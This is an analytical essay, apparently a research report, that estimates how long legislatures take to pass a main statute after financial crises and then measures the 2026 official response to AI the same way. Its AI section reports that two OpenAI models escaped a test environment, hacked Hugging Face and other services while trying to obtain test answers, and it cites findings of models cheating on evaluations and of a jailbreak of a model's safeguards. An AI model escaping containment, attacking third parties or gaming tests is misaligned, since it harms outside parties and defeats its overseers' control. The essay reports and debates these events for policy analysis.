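The result is fragile, however. It disappears when the model accounts for years when many countries had scandals and new rules at the same time, and it holds only from 1946 to the early 1970s. Part of the reason may be that scandals became too common for the test to work. The 26 countries together averaged about four a year before 1970 and 33 a year afterwards. Regulations also tended to come before scandals, perhaps because a new rule turns a tolerated practice into a recognized offence. The study leaves out general financial crises, so it provides some evidence about cases like Enron but little about bank panics.

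The nearest equivalent for banking is Romano's list of 25 important American laws from 1927 to 2010. Ten came during a crisis or within two years of its end. Romano estimates that the odds of such a law in any given year were nearly four times as high in those periods as at other times. But the other fifteen came in ordinary times, which fits Ohlrogge's doubts about the link for banking. Neither study measures how long Congress took.

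### Ideology, institutions and interests

McCarty and colleagues blame slow responses on ideology, institutions, and organized interests. Ideology and institutions together stopped bank reform in 1874. Firms can find politicians who already agree with them, and to stop a bill they need to win at only one of the many points where it can be blocked.

All of this was true in both the fast and the slow cases, so it explains why delay is normal but not why the completed American lags range from 8 to 74 months. American institutions changed too little over the period to explain much of that variation.

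Interests varied more, and they help explain why Britain needed only ten months after its 1878 crisis and Germany eleven years after its 1873 crisis. Savings and loans had strong reasons to prefer delay, because the insolvent ones wanted to stay open and the healthy ones did not want to pay the higher fees needed to close the others. But industry preferences did not always determine the speed of the response. Visa, MasterCard and other creditors needed seven years to win the 2005 law that made personal bankruptcy harder, and accountants' opposition did not stop Congress from quickly passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

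*Political Fortunes* borrows an explanation for this from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In ordinary times, policy reflects the balance of power among moneyed interests. When a crisis gets the public's attention, politicians follow the voters instead, until attention fades and those interests regain their influence. This would explain why the Senate passed the Sarbanes-Oxley bill within three weeks of the WorldCom scandal, and why the plan to move index futures to the SEC failed after share prices had recovered. Public attention may therefore be a better predictor than the industry's position, though it is harder to measure for 1884 than for today.

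The essay also predicted that polarization would keep slowing responses, because a party out of power would rather block a bill than compromise. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act that same year, though, after a shorter lag than for any earlier American banking crisis in the record. None of the three later crises has led to a main statute, which fits the prediction better. But two of the three did light damage, and even a less divided Congress might not have acted on them.

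### Whether fast laws are worse laws

A ready-made draft may speed up a response, but Romano thinks such drafts are usually poor, because hurried legislators pick up proposals that activists wrote earlier to solve other problems. Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on independent audit committees and the other services auditors provide. Research before the act gave little reason to think that these rules would improve companies' performance or prevent audit failures, and Romano adds that they apparently did nothing to help financial firms survive the crisis of 2007–09. That last point is weak, because Congress designed the rules to prevent accounting fraud, not bank runs.

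Romano's other complaint, that crisis laws are hard to revise, is stronger. Large firms may come to like a rule they once opposed. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, said in 2015 that heavy regulation was "a bit of a moat" that protected the firm from new competitors.

Romano also suggested in 2014 that crisis laws leave so much to agencies because legislators can then take credit for acting and blame the agencies if the law fails. The later study of banking laws gives this little support. Crisis laws scored about twice as high as other laws on a measure of the discretion they gave agencies (0.34 against 0.18), but the difference was not statistically significant. Congress seems to rely on agencies for banking rules whether or not there has been a crisis.

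Romano describes and disputes a different view from John Coffee, another legal scholar, who thinks regulation follows a "regulatory sine curve", tightening for a time, loosening, and then tightening again. If Coffee is right, a crisis law is more likely to be weakened too soon than to last too long. Romano replies that the number of binding words in federal banking regulations rose from 1915 to 2015 with only a few short dips.

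Coffee and Romano may both be right, because a count of words doesn't measure how strict the rules are. When Congress raised the threshold for stricter bank supervision in 2018, it freed many banks from that supervision, but changing one number removes no binding words. Romano acknowledges that the method also misses lax enforcement. Coffee's curve better describes how the Dodd-Frank Act has fared so far, while Romano's figures show that the rulebook still gets longer when the rules get easier.

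There is little evidence that haste makes laws worse. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* reports that crisis laws often skip a legislative hearing and reach the House floor under rules that restrict amendments. That is a good reason to expect mistakes, but it does not show that crisis laws contain more of them. A law passed quickly may also draw on an old proposal that has had years of scrutiny. Members of Congress had been proposing deposit insurance since 1886, and it suited the problem of 1933 very well.

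Romano proposes giving crisis laws an expiry date, so that Congress has to review them once it knows more. Temporary laws set a deadline for reform in the United States after the panic of 1907 and in Britain after Northern Rock. Both governments were replacing emergency measures they could not easily do without. An expiry date on a main statute that banks disliked could weaken regulation instead, since the banks would only have to block its renewal.

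### Which predictors survive

Some legal scholars doubt that anyone can predict which events will lead to a financial law. They studied seven American laws from 1913 to 2020 and found that the triggers included close elections, a huge bank merger and a pandemic as well as crises. The coalitions behind the laws were temporary, and Congress rarely passed the original proposals unchanged. Several cases in this record support their doubts. Nobody could have known in December 2001 that a second accounting scandal would save the Senate's bill, or in 1907 that Woodrow Wilson would decide who controlled the central bank.

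However, a study of seven laws that passed cannot show how often similar events led to no law. Averages can also be useful even when individual cases are uncertain. An insurer can learn that wooden houses burn down more often without knowing which houses will burn.

Damage is the best-supported predictor of whether a law follows. The most useful signs of a fast response are an existing proposal that still has respectable backers and an election close enough to bring in a government willing to pass it. An expiring emergency law may also be a useful sign, but only two cases support that. A change of party, an existing agency and the industry's position are much weaker predictors on their own.

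Even the link with damage is fragile. If damage made no difference, a gap as large as the one between heavy crises (nine of twelve) and light ones (one of six) would appear by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Moving Northern Rock, whose depositors lost nothing, from heavy to light raises that to about 9 per cent. Anyone who grades these cases also knows how they ended, and may be tempted to call a crisis heavy because a law followed.

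The eighteen cases are also not all independent. The same Congress responded to the crash of 1929 and the panic of 1930, and Northern Rock and Lehman were part of one international crisis. Only ten of the lags are complete, and with at least five possible explanations for so few lags, some will seem to fit by luck.

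## From the historical lags to a probability

In this record, about one in three crises led to a main statute within three years, and about one in ten did within one year. A forecaster could start from these base rates before looking at damage, drafts or elections. Calculating them requires a method that includes the eight censored crises without guessing when, or whether, their laws will come.

### How the calculation works

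Medical researchers face the same problem when a study of treated patients ends while some are still alive. They usually handle it with the Kaplan-Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that each patient adds information for as long as researchers know that the event, such as death, has not happened. Here each crisis is treated as a patient and its main statute as the death.

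The method estimates S(t), the probability that a crisis still has no main statute t months after its trigger:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The formula has one bracket for each month, up to and including month t, in which a law passed. In each bracket, d is the number of laws passed that month, and n is the number of crises that still had no law just before it. The subscripts number these months in order. The probability of a law within t months is 1 − S(t).

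We multiply the brackets because each one is a conditional probability. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* gives the example of a patient in intensive care, whose chance of surviving three days is the chance of surviving the first day, times the chance of surviving the second after surviving the first, times the chance of surviving the third after surviving the first two. A censored crisis counts towards n until its observation period ends, so n falls both when a law passes and when a censored crisis drops out, as *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* sets out.

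The count of months for each crisis stops when the next comparable crisis begins, or on 5 December 2026 if there has been none. The earlier tables instead followed every panic from 1873 to 1893 up to October 1907. The count for 1873 now stops after 127 months, when the panic of 1884 began, because any later law would have been a response to at least two panics.

### Eight crises by hand

The table covers eight American crises. Five led to laws, and the exceptions are the panic of 1873, Long-Term Capital Management and Silicon Valley Bank.

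| Month | Crisis | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Enron: law | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 22 | Lehman: law | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.750 |
| 36 | Crash of 1987: law | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.625 |
| 43 | Crash of 1929: law | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.500 |
| 44 | Silicon Valley Bank: count stops | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 74 | Panic of 1907: law | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.333 |
| 119 | Long-Term Capital Management: count stops | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
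| 127 | Panic of 1873: count stops | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |

The chance of a law within 12 months is 1 − 0.875, or about 13 per cent. It is 25 per cent within 24 months and 38 per cent within 36. When Silicon Valley Bank drops out at month 44, S(t) stays the same but n falls from four to three, so the 1913 law lowers S(t) by a third instead of a quarter.

The median lag is the month when S(t) first reaches one half, month 43 here. This choice is partly a convention, since S(t) stays at exactly one half until month 74. Leaving out the three censored crises would give a median of 36 months, a 60 per cent chance of a law within three years, and certainty after about six years.

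The 13 per cent chance of a law within a year comes entirely from Enron, an accounting scandal with no run on the banks. None of the other seven crises led to a law that quickly, and without Enron the median lag rises to 74 months.

### Adding the less famous crises

The panics of 1884, 1890 and 1893 led to no law, and their counts stop after 78, 29 and 173 months. Adding them brings the total to eleven crises. S(t) at month 74 is then 10/11 × 9/10 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 4/5, or 0.49, so the median lag rises from 43 months to 74.

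The savings and loan failures add a law that took 53 months. The lag for FTX depends on whether the stablecoin law of July 2025 counts as the response. If it does, the lag is 32 months and the median for the thirteen crises is 53 months. If it doesn't, FTX still has no main statute after 48 months, as in the earlier tables, and the median is 74 months.

The next table shows the percentage chance of a law within a given number of months. FTX counts as censored in every row that includes it, except the third.

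| Crises included | Number | 12 | 24 | 36 | 60 | 120 | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight above | 8 | 13 | 25 | 38 | 50 | 67 | 43 |
| With 1884, 1890 and 1893 | 11 | 9 | 18 | 28 | 39 | 51 | 74 |
| With savings and loans, and FTX as a law | 13 | 8 | 15 | 32 | 51 | 61 | 53 |
| The same thirteen, FTX censored | 13 | 8 | 15 | 24 | 44 | 55 | 74 |
| All American cases | 15 | 7 | 13 | 28 | 44 | 54 | 74 |
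| With Britain and Germany | 18 | 11 | 22 | 34 | 48 | 55 | 74 |
| American cases since 1929 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 67 | 67 | 43 |
| Crises with heavy damage | 12 | 17 | 33 | 42 | 60 | 70 | 43 |

The chance of a law within a given period is more useful than the median lag, because changing one case can shift the median by years. If the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank had led to a law after 40 months, the median for all eighteen crises would fall from 74 months to 53, but the chance of a law within five years would rise only from 48 to 53 per cent.

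The curve also flattens. Every American law in the record came within 74 months, and the only later one was Germany's company law, at 134 months. The curve may never reach zero as a mortality curve does, because some crises may never lead to a law. Among the eighteen crises, one that still had no law after 48 months had about a one in four chance of getting one by month 74.

The last row is the better starting point for a crisis that has just done heavy damage. For light crises, the estimated chance is only 20 per cent even after ten years. The crises were graded with hindsight, which probably exaggerates the gap between heavy and light ones. In the first weeks of a crisis, it may not be clear how bad the damage will be.

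### How far chance could move the figures

Eight crises are a very small sample, whereas Clark and colleagues illustrate the same method with 825 women who had ovarian cancer. The standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate is likely to miss by chance, is therefore large. For the 38 per cent chance within 36 months, it is the square root of 0.625 × 0.375 ÷ 8, or about 17 percentage points. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a range from few cases, gives a 95 per cent range of about 14 to 69 per cent. The eight cases are thus compatible with a law within three years being either unlikely or more likely than not.

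The effective sample shrinks further as crises drop out. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* describes a correction that estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of cases left just after a date by S(t). At 74 months, two crises remain and S(t) is one third, so the effective sample size is six rather than eight, and the standard error is 19 percentage points. According to the same paper, Greenwood's formula, which much statistical software uses, makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

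Separate ranges for each month are also a poor guide to the curve as a whole. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* reports a simulation of 1,000 samples, each with 200 cases and a known true curve. The usual 95 per cent ranges contained the entire curve in only 38.8 per cent of the samples. Anyone who draws such ranges around these lags and assumes that the whole true curve lies within them will be far too confident.

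Using all eighteen crises would cut the standard error at 36 months to about 12 points, but only if the crises were independent. The multiplication assumes this, as Clark and colleagues note. However, 1929 overlaps with 1930 and Northern Rock with Lehman, and the panics of 1873, 1884, 1890 and 1893 all struck the same unreformed banking system. One could argue that Congress failed to fix that system once, over 34 years, rather than four times. Counting the failure once gives the eight-crisis figure of 38 per cent within three years, and counting it four times gives 28 per cent.

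### When the count stops

The method also assumes that a crisis that drops out was as likely to get a law later as the crises that remain. Clark and colleagues give the example of a drug trial, where the assumption fails if patients leave because they are getting worse. A similar problem arises when Silicon Valley Bank drops out at month 44. The method gives it the same prospects as the panic of 1907 had at that stage, when a national commission was already working on a central bank. No comparable effort exists for Silicon Valley Bank, so the estimated chance of a law after month 44 is probably too high.

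Stopping at the next crisis also requires somebody to decide which crisis is comparable. The count for Long-Term Capital Management runs to Lehman's failure. Stopping it at Enron's bankruptcy instead, after 38 months, would raise the ten-year chance in the eight-crisis run from 67 to 77 per cent. Following the panic of 1890 to October 1907 would have the opposite effect, and S(t) would never fall to one half in the eleven-crisis run, leaving it with no median.

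Fifteen of the eighteen crises are also American. The two British laws took 10 and 17 months, faster than any American law except the one after Enron. This is a reason to adjust the American curve before applying it to other countries, though two cases are too few to show that parliaments are quicker than Congress.

American institutions have also changed. The country had no central bank before 1914 and no SEC before 1934. Based on the crises since 1929, the chance of a law within three years is 40 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for all American cases. A forecaster might prefer the modern figure because it reflects institutions closer to today's, but it is too high for the next crisis if Congress has become less able to legislate since 2010.

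### Deciding what counts as a law

Choices about how to code events can change the curve more than the statistical corrections do. For example, the stablecoin law could be counted as the response to FTX because its supporters saw it as the first half of a larger reform. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the second half, a bill on crypto exchanges, the "next logical step." But the exchange bill, which is the half that would have covered FTX, got 49 votes against 50, well short of the 60 it needed, with every Democrat and four Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

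On a lenient reading, the housing law of July 2026 could also count as the response to Silicon Valley Bank. Cooley's *Key Financial Services Provisions in the ROAD to Housing Act*, from a law firm, lists changes to the rules on brokered deposits, which banks obtain through intermediaries, and says the act became law on 11 July after President Trump neither signed nor vetoed it. ICBA's *Deposit Insurance* (2026), a briefing from a lobby for small banks, includes relief from those rules among the proposals in the debate that Silicon Valley Bank's collapse started. Counting the law would give a lag of 40 months and move the median of the eight-crisis run from 43 months to 40. However, Seay (2026) describes the bank provisions as relief that banking groups had sought to reduce their capital and regulatory burdens. Because it mainly loosens rules, the law is a weak candidate for the main statute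 responding to the bank's failure.

Lenient coding throughout would make the lags much shorter. It would count the currency act of 1874 as a response to the panic of 1873 (9 months), the emergency currency law of 1908 as a response to the panic of 1907 (7 months), and the savings and loan law of 1987 as a response to the Ohio closures (29 months), along with the stablecoin and housing laws. Across the thirteen crises, the chance of a law would then be 23 per cent within a year and 56 per cent within three, with a median lag of 36 months. Under the stricter coding, the chance is 8 per cent within a year and 24 per cent within three, and the median lag is 74 months.

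Each of the five lenient choices has an argument behind it, and someone who wanted to show that governments respond quickly could make them all without inventing a date. The strict figures are still the better guide to when the rules for banks or markets will change. The lenient ones are better for estimating how soon Congress will pass something with the crisis in mind.

### Counting to the rules instead of the law

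The lag is longer for all five laws in the eight-crisis run if it is measured to the date firms had to comply rather than the date the law passed, except on one reading of the law after 1987.

| Crisis | Months to the law | Months to the rules | Event that ends the longer count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 8 | 35 | Large companies report on internal controls |
| Lehman | 22 | 65 at most | Agencies finish half the required rules |
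| Crash of 1987 | 36 | 36 or 294 | Emergency powers apply at once, or brokers start keeping large-trader records |
| Crash of 1929 | 43 | 45 | Companies must register new securities |
| Panic of 1907 | 74 | 85 | The Reserve Banks open |

The chance of having rules within two years falls from 25 per cent to zero. If the emergency powers count as the rules for 1987, the chance within five years falls from 50 to 40 per cent and the median lag rises from 43 months to 65. If the large-trader records count instead, the chance within five years is 27 per cent and the median lag is 85 months.

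The stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, shows the same gap. Regulators missed the 18 July 2026 deadline for its final rules, with several proposals still open for comment (The Block, *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules*, 2026). Zaslowsky notes in *Tips for Issuers Left in Lurch Without Genius Act Final Rules* that agencies often miss such deadlines when several must write rules together, as also happened under Dodd-Frank.

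The law still takes effect by January 2027, 50 months after FTX's bankruptcy. According to Paul Weiss' *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins*, a further restriction on platforms that sell stablecoins begins only in July 2028, 68 months after the bankruptcy.

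## The official response to AI so far, measured the same way

By 5 December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI models. The first incident from which a regulatory lag could reasonably be measured had happened only four and a half months earlier. The European Union, California and New York had legislated before that incident, without a prior crisis, so their laws have no regulatory lag. Their implementation lags run from three months to four years.

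### Laws that came before a crisis

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it came into force 39 months later, on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The act departs from the pattern Banner found in financial regulation, where new technology rarely prompted rules until prices crashed. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, but the release of ChatGPT 19 months later led legislators to add some.

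The ban on certain uses applied after six months and the duties for general-purpose models after twelve. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed them by 16 and 12 months, largely because the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. A company that sells software for screening job applicants now has until December 2027 to comply, 79 months after the Commission's proposal.

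California moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing a tougher bill. The vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, an idea raised again in Congress in 2026. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the issue, and their June 2025 report served the same purpose as an official inquiry after a crisis. The 2025 law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days.

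New York's version, the RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and applies from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and puts the new oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

| Law | Months from proposal to law | What firms must do | Applies from | Implementation lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 39 | Stop the banned uses | February 2025 | 6 |
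| EU AI Act | 39 | Document general-purpose models | August 2025 | 12 |
| EU AI Act | 39 | Meet the high-risk duties | December 2027 | 40 (originally 24) |
| EU AI Act | 39 | Meet them for AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 48 (originally 36) |
| California's law | 9 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | January 2026 | 3 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 9 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | January 2027 | 12 |

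The state laws could apply quickly because they mostly require disclosure, and several of the largest developers were already publishing safety plans. The Securities Act of 1933, also a disclosure law, took effect in two months. The EU's high-risk duties govern how firms build and test their products, so they are closer to the Volcker rule, which took five years.

### The July incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them not yet released, had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down. Nobody had told them to attack another company. They were trying to get the test's answers instead of solving it.

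According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, OpenAI's models escaped around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose system was responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July. On 28 July it added that the models had also got into accounts on other companies' services.

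Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and cancelled the stolen credentials. The models had reached only a limited set of its internal data. The damage was light by the standard used above for financial crises, since no savers, investors or taxpayers lost money.

A trigger only has to be a dated event, though, and 21 July is the best choice because officials learned that day who was responsible. Counting from the break-in would add ten days to every lag below, which matters because some of the lags are that short.

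The count could also start in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes how this alarmed national security officials and financial regulators, and how the Trump administration's hands-off policy began to shift. In early June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release, but ruled out any mandatory licence.

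Later that week the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, its publicly available counterpart, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to switch the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later. They are the closest thing to an emergency measure in the AI record, and they came before the July incident. Mythos caused alarm but no comparable accident, so counting from April would measure the response to a new technology, whereas the financial lags measure the response to a crisis.

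### Bills within two days

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in an emergency such as a loss of control. A company that ignored the order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The same day, six other House members from both parties proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit to independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

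That speed is weak evidence of how fast Congress can legislate, because many of the ideas were older. On 25 June, Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents. Three weeks earlier, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had released a draft bill, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described as joining the "growing ranks" of AI frameworks in Congress. Their bill would make large developers publish their safety plans, much as California does.

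Officials have investigated less than they have legislated. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask why the company had apparently failed to notice the attack while it was happening (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They requested a briefing rather than a public hearing. Trump's technology adviser also received a briefing. After the 1987 crash, by comparison, Reagan's task force published a full report in under three months.

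### Two bills, two objections

By mid-September, Congress had several competing bills, none of them close to a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had united behind a plan. Companies had by then issued new warnings about their own models, and Trump dismissed the issue as a "hoax". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and argued that a moratorium would give China the lead.

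Two senators then sought unanimous consent, which passes a bill at once unless somebody objects. On 16 September, 57 days after the disclosure, the Republican John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the company, not the government. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused because he thought another study would mean more delay. He told Fox News, in *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), that his party had "no appetite" for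 regulating AI.

On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried the same route with a broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said the bill gave the board too much authority and left the growing number of state laws in place.

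A single senator can stop unanimous consent, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, so neither objection was a defeat on the merits. Either bill could still go through a committee and a vote, though Warner's bill did not yet have a number. Cruz was working on a rival bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that morning that the talks had stalled, and Congress was about to leave Washington for the midterm elections.

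The two attempts are better evidence of what senators disagreed about. Paul thought Congress knew too little to legislate, while Cruz wanted a federal law only if it also dealt with state laws. Cruz's condition may be harder to meet than Paul's objection, because Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

### The accord of 29 September

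On the day Cruz objected, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's new name for AI. The accord came 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, a shorter lag than for any main statute in the financial record or for the stock exchanges' circuit breakers after 1987.

The July incident explains only part of that timing. Johnson announced on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning the companies, after fresh warnings that month, so the September warnings may have prompted the accord as much as the July incident did. Enron's collapse and WorldCom's accounting scandal similarly combined to prompt regulation in 2002. Still, the accord directly addresses the July problem by including a request that companies make sure their models do not hack other systems. Anthropic and Meta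 had by then disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Its four layers will look familiar to anyone who has worked in the finance department of a listed company.

| The accord | The equivalent in a company's accounts |
|---|---|
| Controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Controls that catch errors and fraud |
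| An internal team that tests those controls | Internal audit |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | An outside accounting firm |
| An independent committee of the board, which receives the reports | The audit committee |

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the table adds the number of days from OpenAI's disclosure to each one.

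| Date | Step | Days from 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2026 | Two House bills | 2 |
| 31 July | Request for a briefing | 10 |
| 16 September | Paul stops Kennedy's bill | 57 |
| 29 September | Cruz stops Warner's bill, companies sign the accord | 70 |
| 3 December | Companies agree dates | 135 |
| 31 December | Internal team formed, auditor hired, plan for controls announced | 163 |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for controls in place, board committees aim to meet | 194 |

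Large companies had 27 months after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act before they had to report on their internal controls. The AI companies have given themselves four months from signing. They can go faster partly because they are writing the standards themselves, whereas an accounting firm checks a company's books against rules that the company did not write. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as promising only "minimum internal standards".

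The difference could determine how useful an audit is. Suppose one company's standard requires its staff to notice an escaped model within an hour, and another's sets no time limit. If each had an escape that went unnoticed for nine days, as OpenAI's did, an honest auditor would fail the first company and might well pass the second. The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and agree on common standards, which would help, but they would still be judging themselves by standards they had set.

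The dates are also easier to meet than they sound. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The House audit bill of 23 July would have gone further by having the Commerce Department accredit the auditors.

The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, knows this model of regulation well. Clayton, now director of national intelligence, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, when its responsibilities included the rules on company audits. The accord's shape may not be his doing, though, because the idea of borrowing from finance was around earlier. Kahn and Forlini reported in July that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under SEC supervision. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google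 DeepMind, had suggested something similar, voluntary at first and mandatory once the tests had proved reliable.

### Warning shot or sales pitch

Many specialists called the July incident a warning shot, an event that shows a larger danger without being a catastrophe. Covino and colleagues say it shows that developers struggle to contain models that can now attack by themselves, and they expect worse incidents. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that the public may have seen only a small part of the problem, because companies come under pressure to disclose incidents that harm others but can keep quiet about those that stay inside their own systems. The article also cites a finding by METR, which tests AI models, that at least one in six of the models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. The July incident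 began with cheating on a test, so this finding makes it look less like an isolated event.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, law professor Kate Klonick (2026) accepts that the incident was serious but disputes the usual account of it. She argues that OpenAI described its own failure of control as proof of how capable its models are, shortly before it was expected to sell shares to the public. If legislators believe that account, she argues, they will try to restrain an over-powerful machine with measures such as a kill switch. In her view, the July incident was instead the failure of an ordinary company that had turned down its safeguards, built a poor enclosure and answered to nobody outside. She favors less dramatic remedies: mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for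 internal testing. She also warns that a bad rule would be hard to remove, as with cookie notices on websites, and Romano makes much the same complaint about financial laws passed after crises.

The dates support Klonick on the kill switch. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its models had escaped, and Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then, so a shutdown order would have come too late. Her contrast is less fair to the House bill, which, as she mentions, would also make companies report safety incidents. Carelessness also cannot fully explain the escape, because the models found a software flaw that nobody had known about. A weaker model might not have escaped from the same badly built enclosure.

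The two sides disagree more about the story than about the remedies. Covino and colleagues also want incident reports and outside checks on safety measures, and also complain that rules tend to miss models that companies use only internally. Klonick's worry about Congress has not come true so far, since the kill-switch bills have stalled and the accord consists of the kind of controls and audits she recommends. But the accord leaves out mandatory reporting and liability, the two items on her list that companies could not simply handle on their own.

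### What is binding today

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses and general-purpose models | Binding |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, but firms need not comply until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's law on frontier developers | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, binding from 1 January 2027 |
| June executive order on testing before release | Voluntary for companies |
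| White House accord and its deadlines | Voluntary |
| Kill-switch, audit and safety-board bills | Not law |

No main statute has yet followed the July incident, so it is a censored case with a lag of at least four months. Four months is too short to call Congress slow, because even the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took eight.

The binding laws would have done little in July. Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, for example, covers a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt. The law also requires companies to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. But those summaries cover expected risks rather than accidents, and what the public knows about July comes mainly from what OpenAI and Hugging Face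 chose to publish.

The accord creates no new legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding. It may still have some indirect legal force, because American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public. A company that promised to hire an external auditor and never did could in principle face a claim for deception. The government can also use older powers, as it did with export controls in June, but those can stop the distribution of a model without setting any standard for how a company tests it.

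A federal statute might not add much to this list, at least at first. The Obernolte-Trahan bill, the broadest of the bipartisan proposals, would override state laws on AI development for three years. If it passed in that form, the lag measured from the July incident would end, and federal law would require developers to publish a safety plan, but some of their existing duties under California law would lapse.

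## Whether the financial record should inform AI forecasts

If the count starts from OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, the curve for all eighteen financial crises gives an 11 per cent chance that Congress will pass a main statute on AI by July 2027, and a 34 per cent chance by July 2029. These figures are sensible starting points for a forecast about Congress, but they are a poor guide to whether a law will arrive in time to be useful. They also change a good deal with the start date.

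### Two starting dates

The obvious alternative starting date is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became an issue legislators needed a view on. Forty-eight months have passed since then without a federal law on the safety of advanced AI, so a forecast must exclude the faster responses in the financial record. The chance of a law by a later month t is 1 − S(t)/S(48), where S(t) is the probability that there is still no law at month t. For all eighteen crises, S is 0.60 at month 48 and 0.52 at month 56, which falls in July 2027. The chance of a law by then is therefore 1 − 0.52/0.60, or about 13 per cent.

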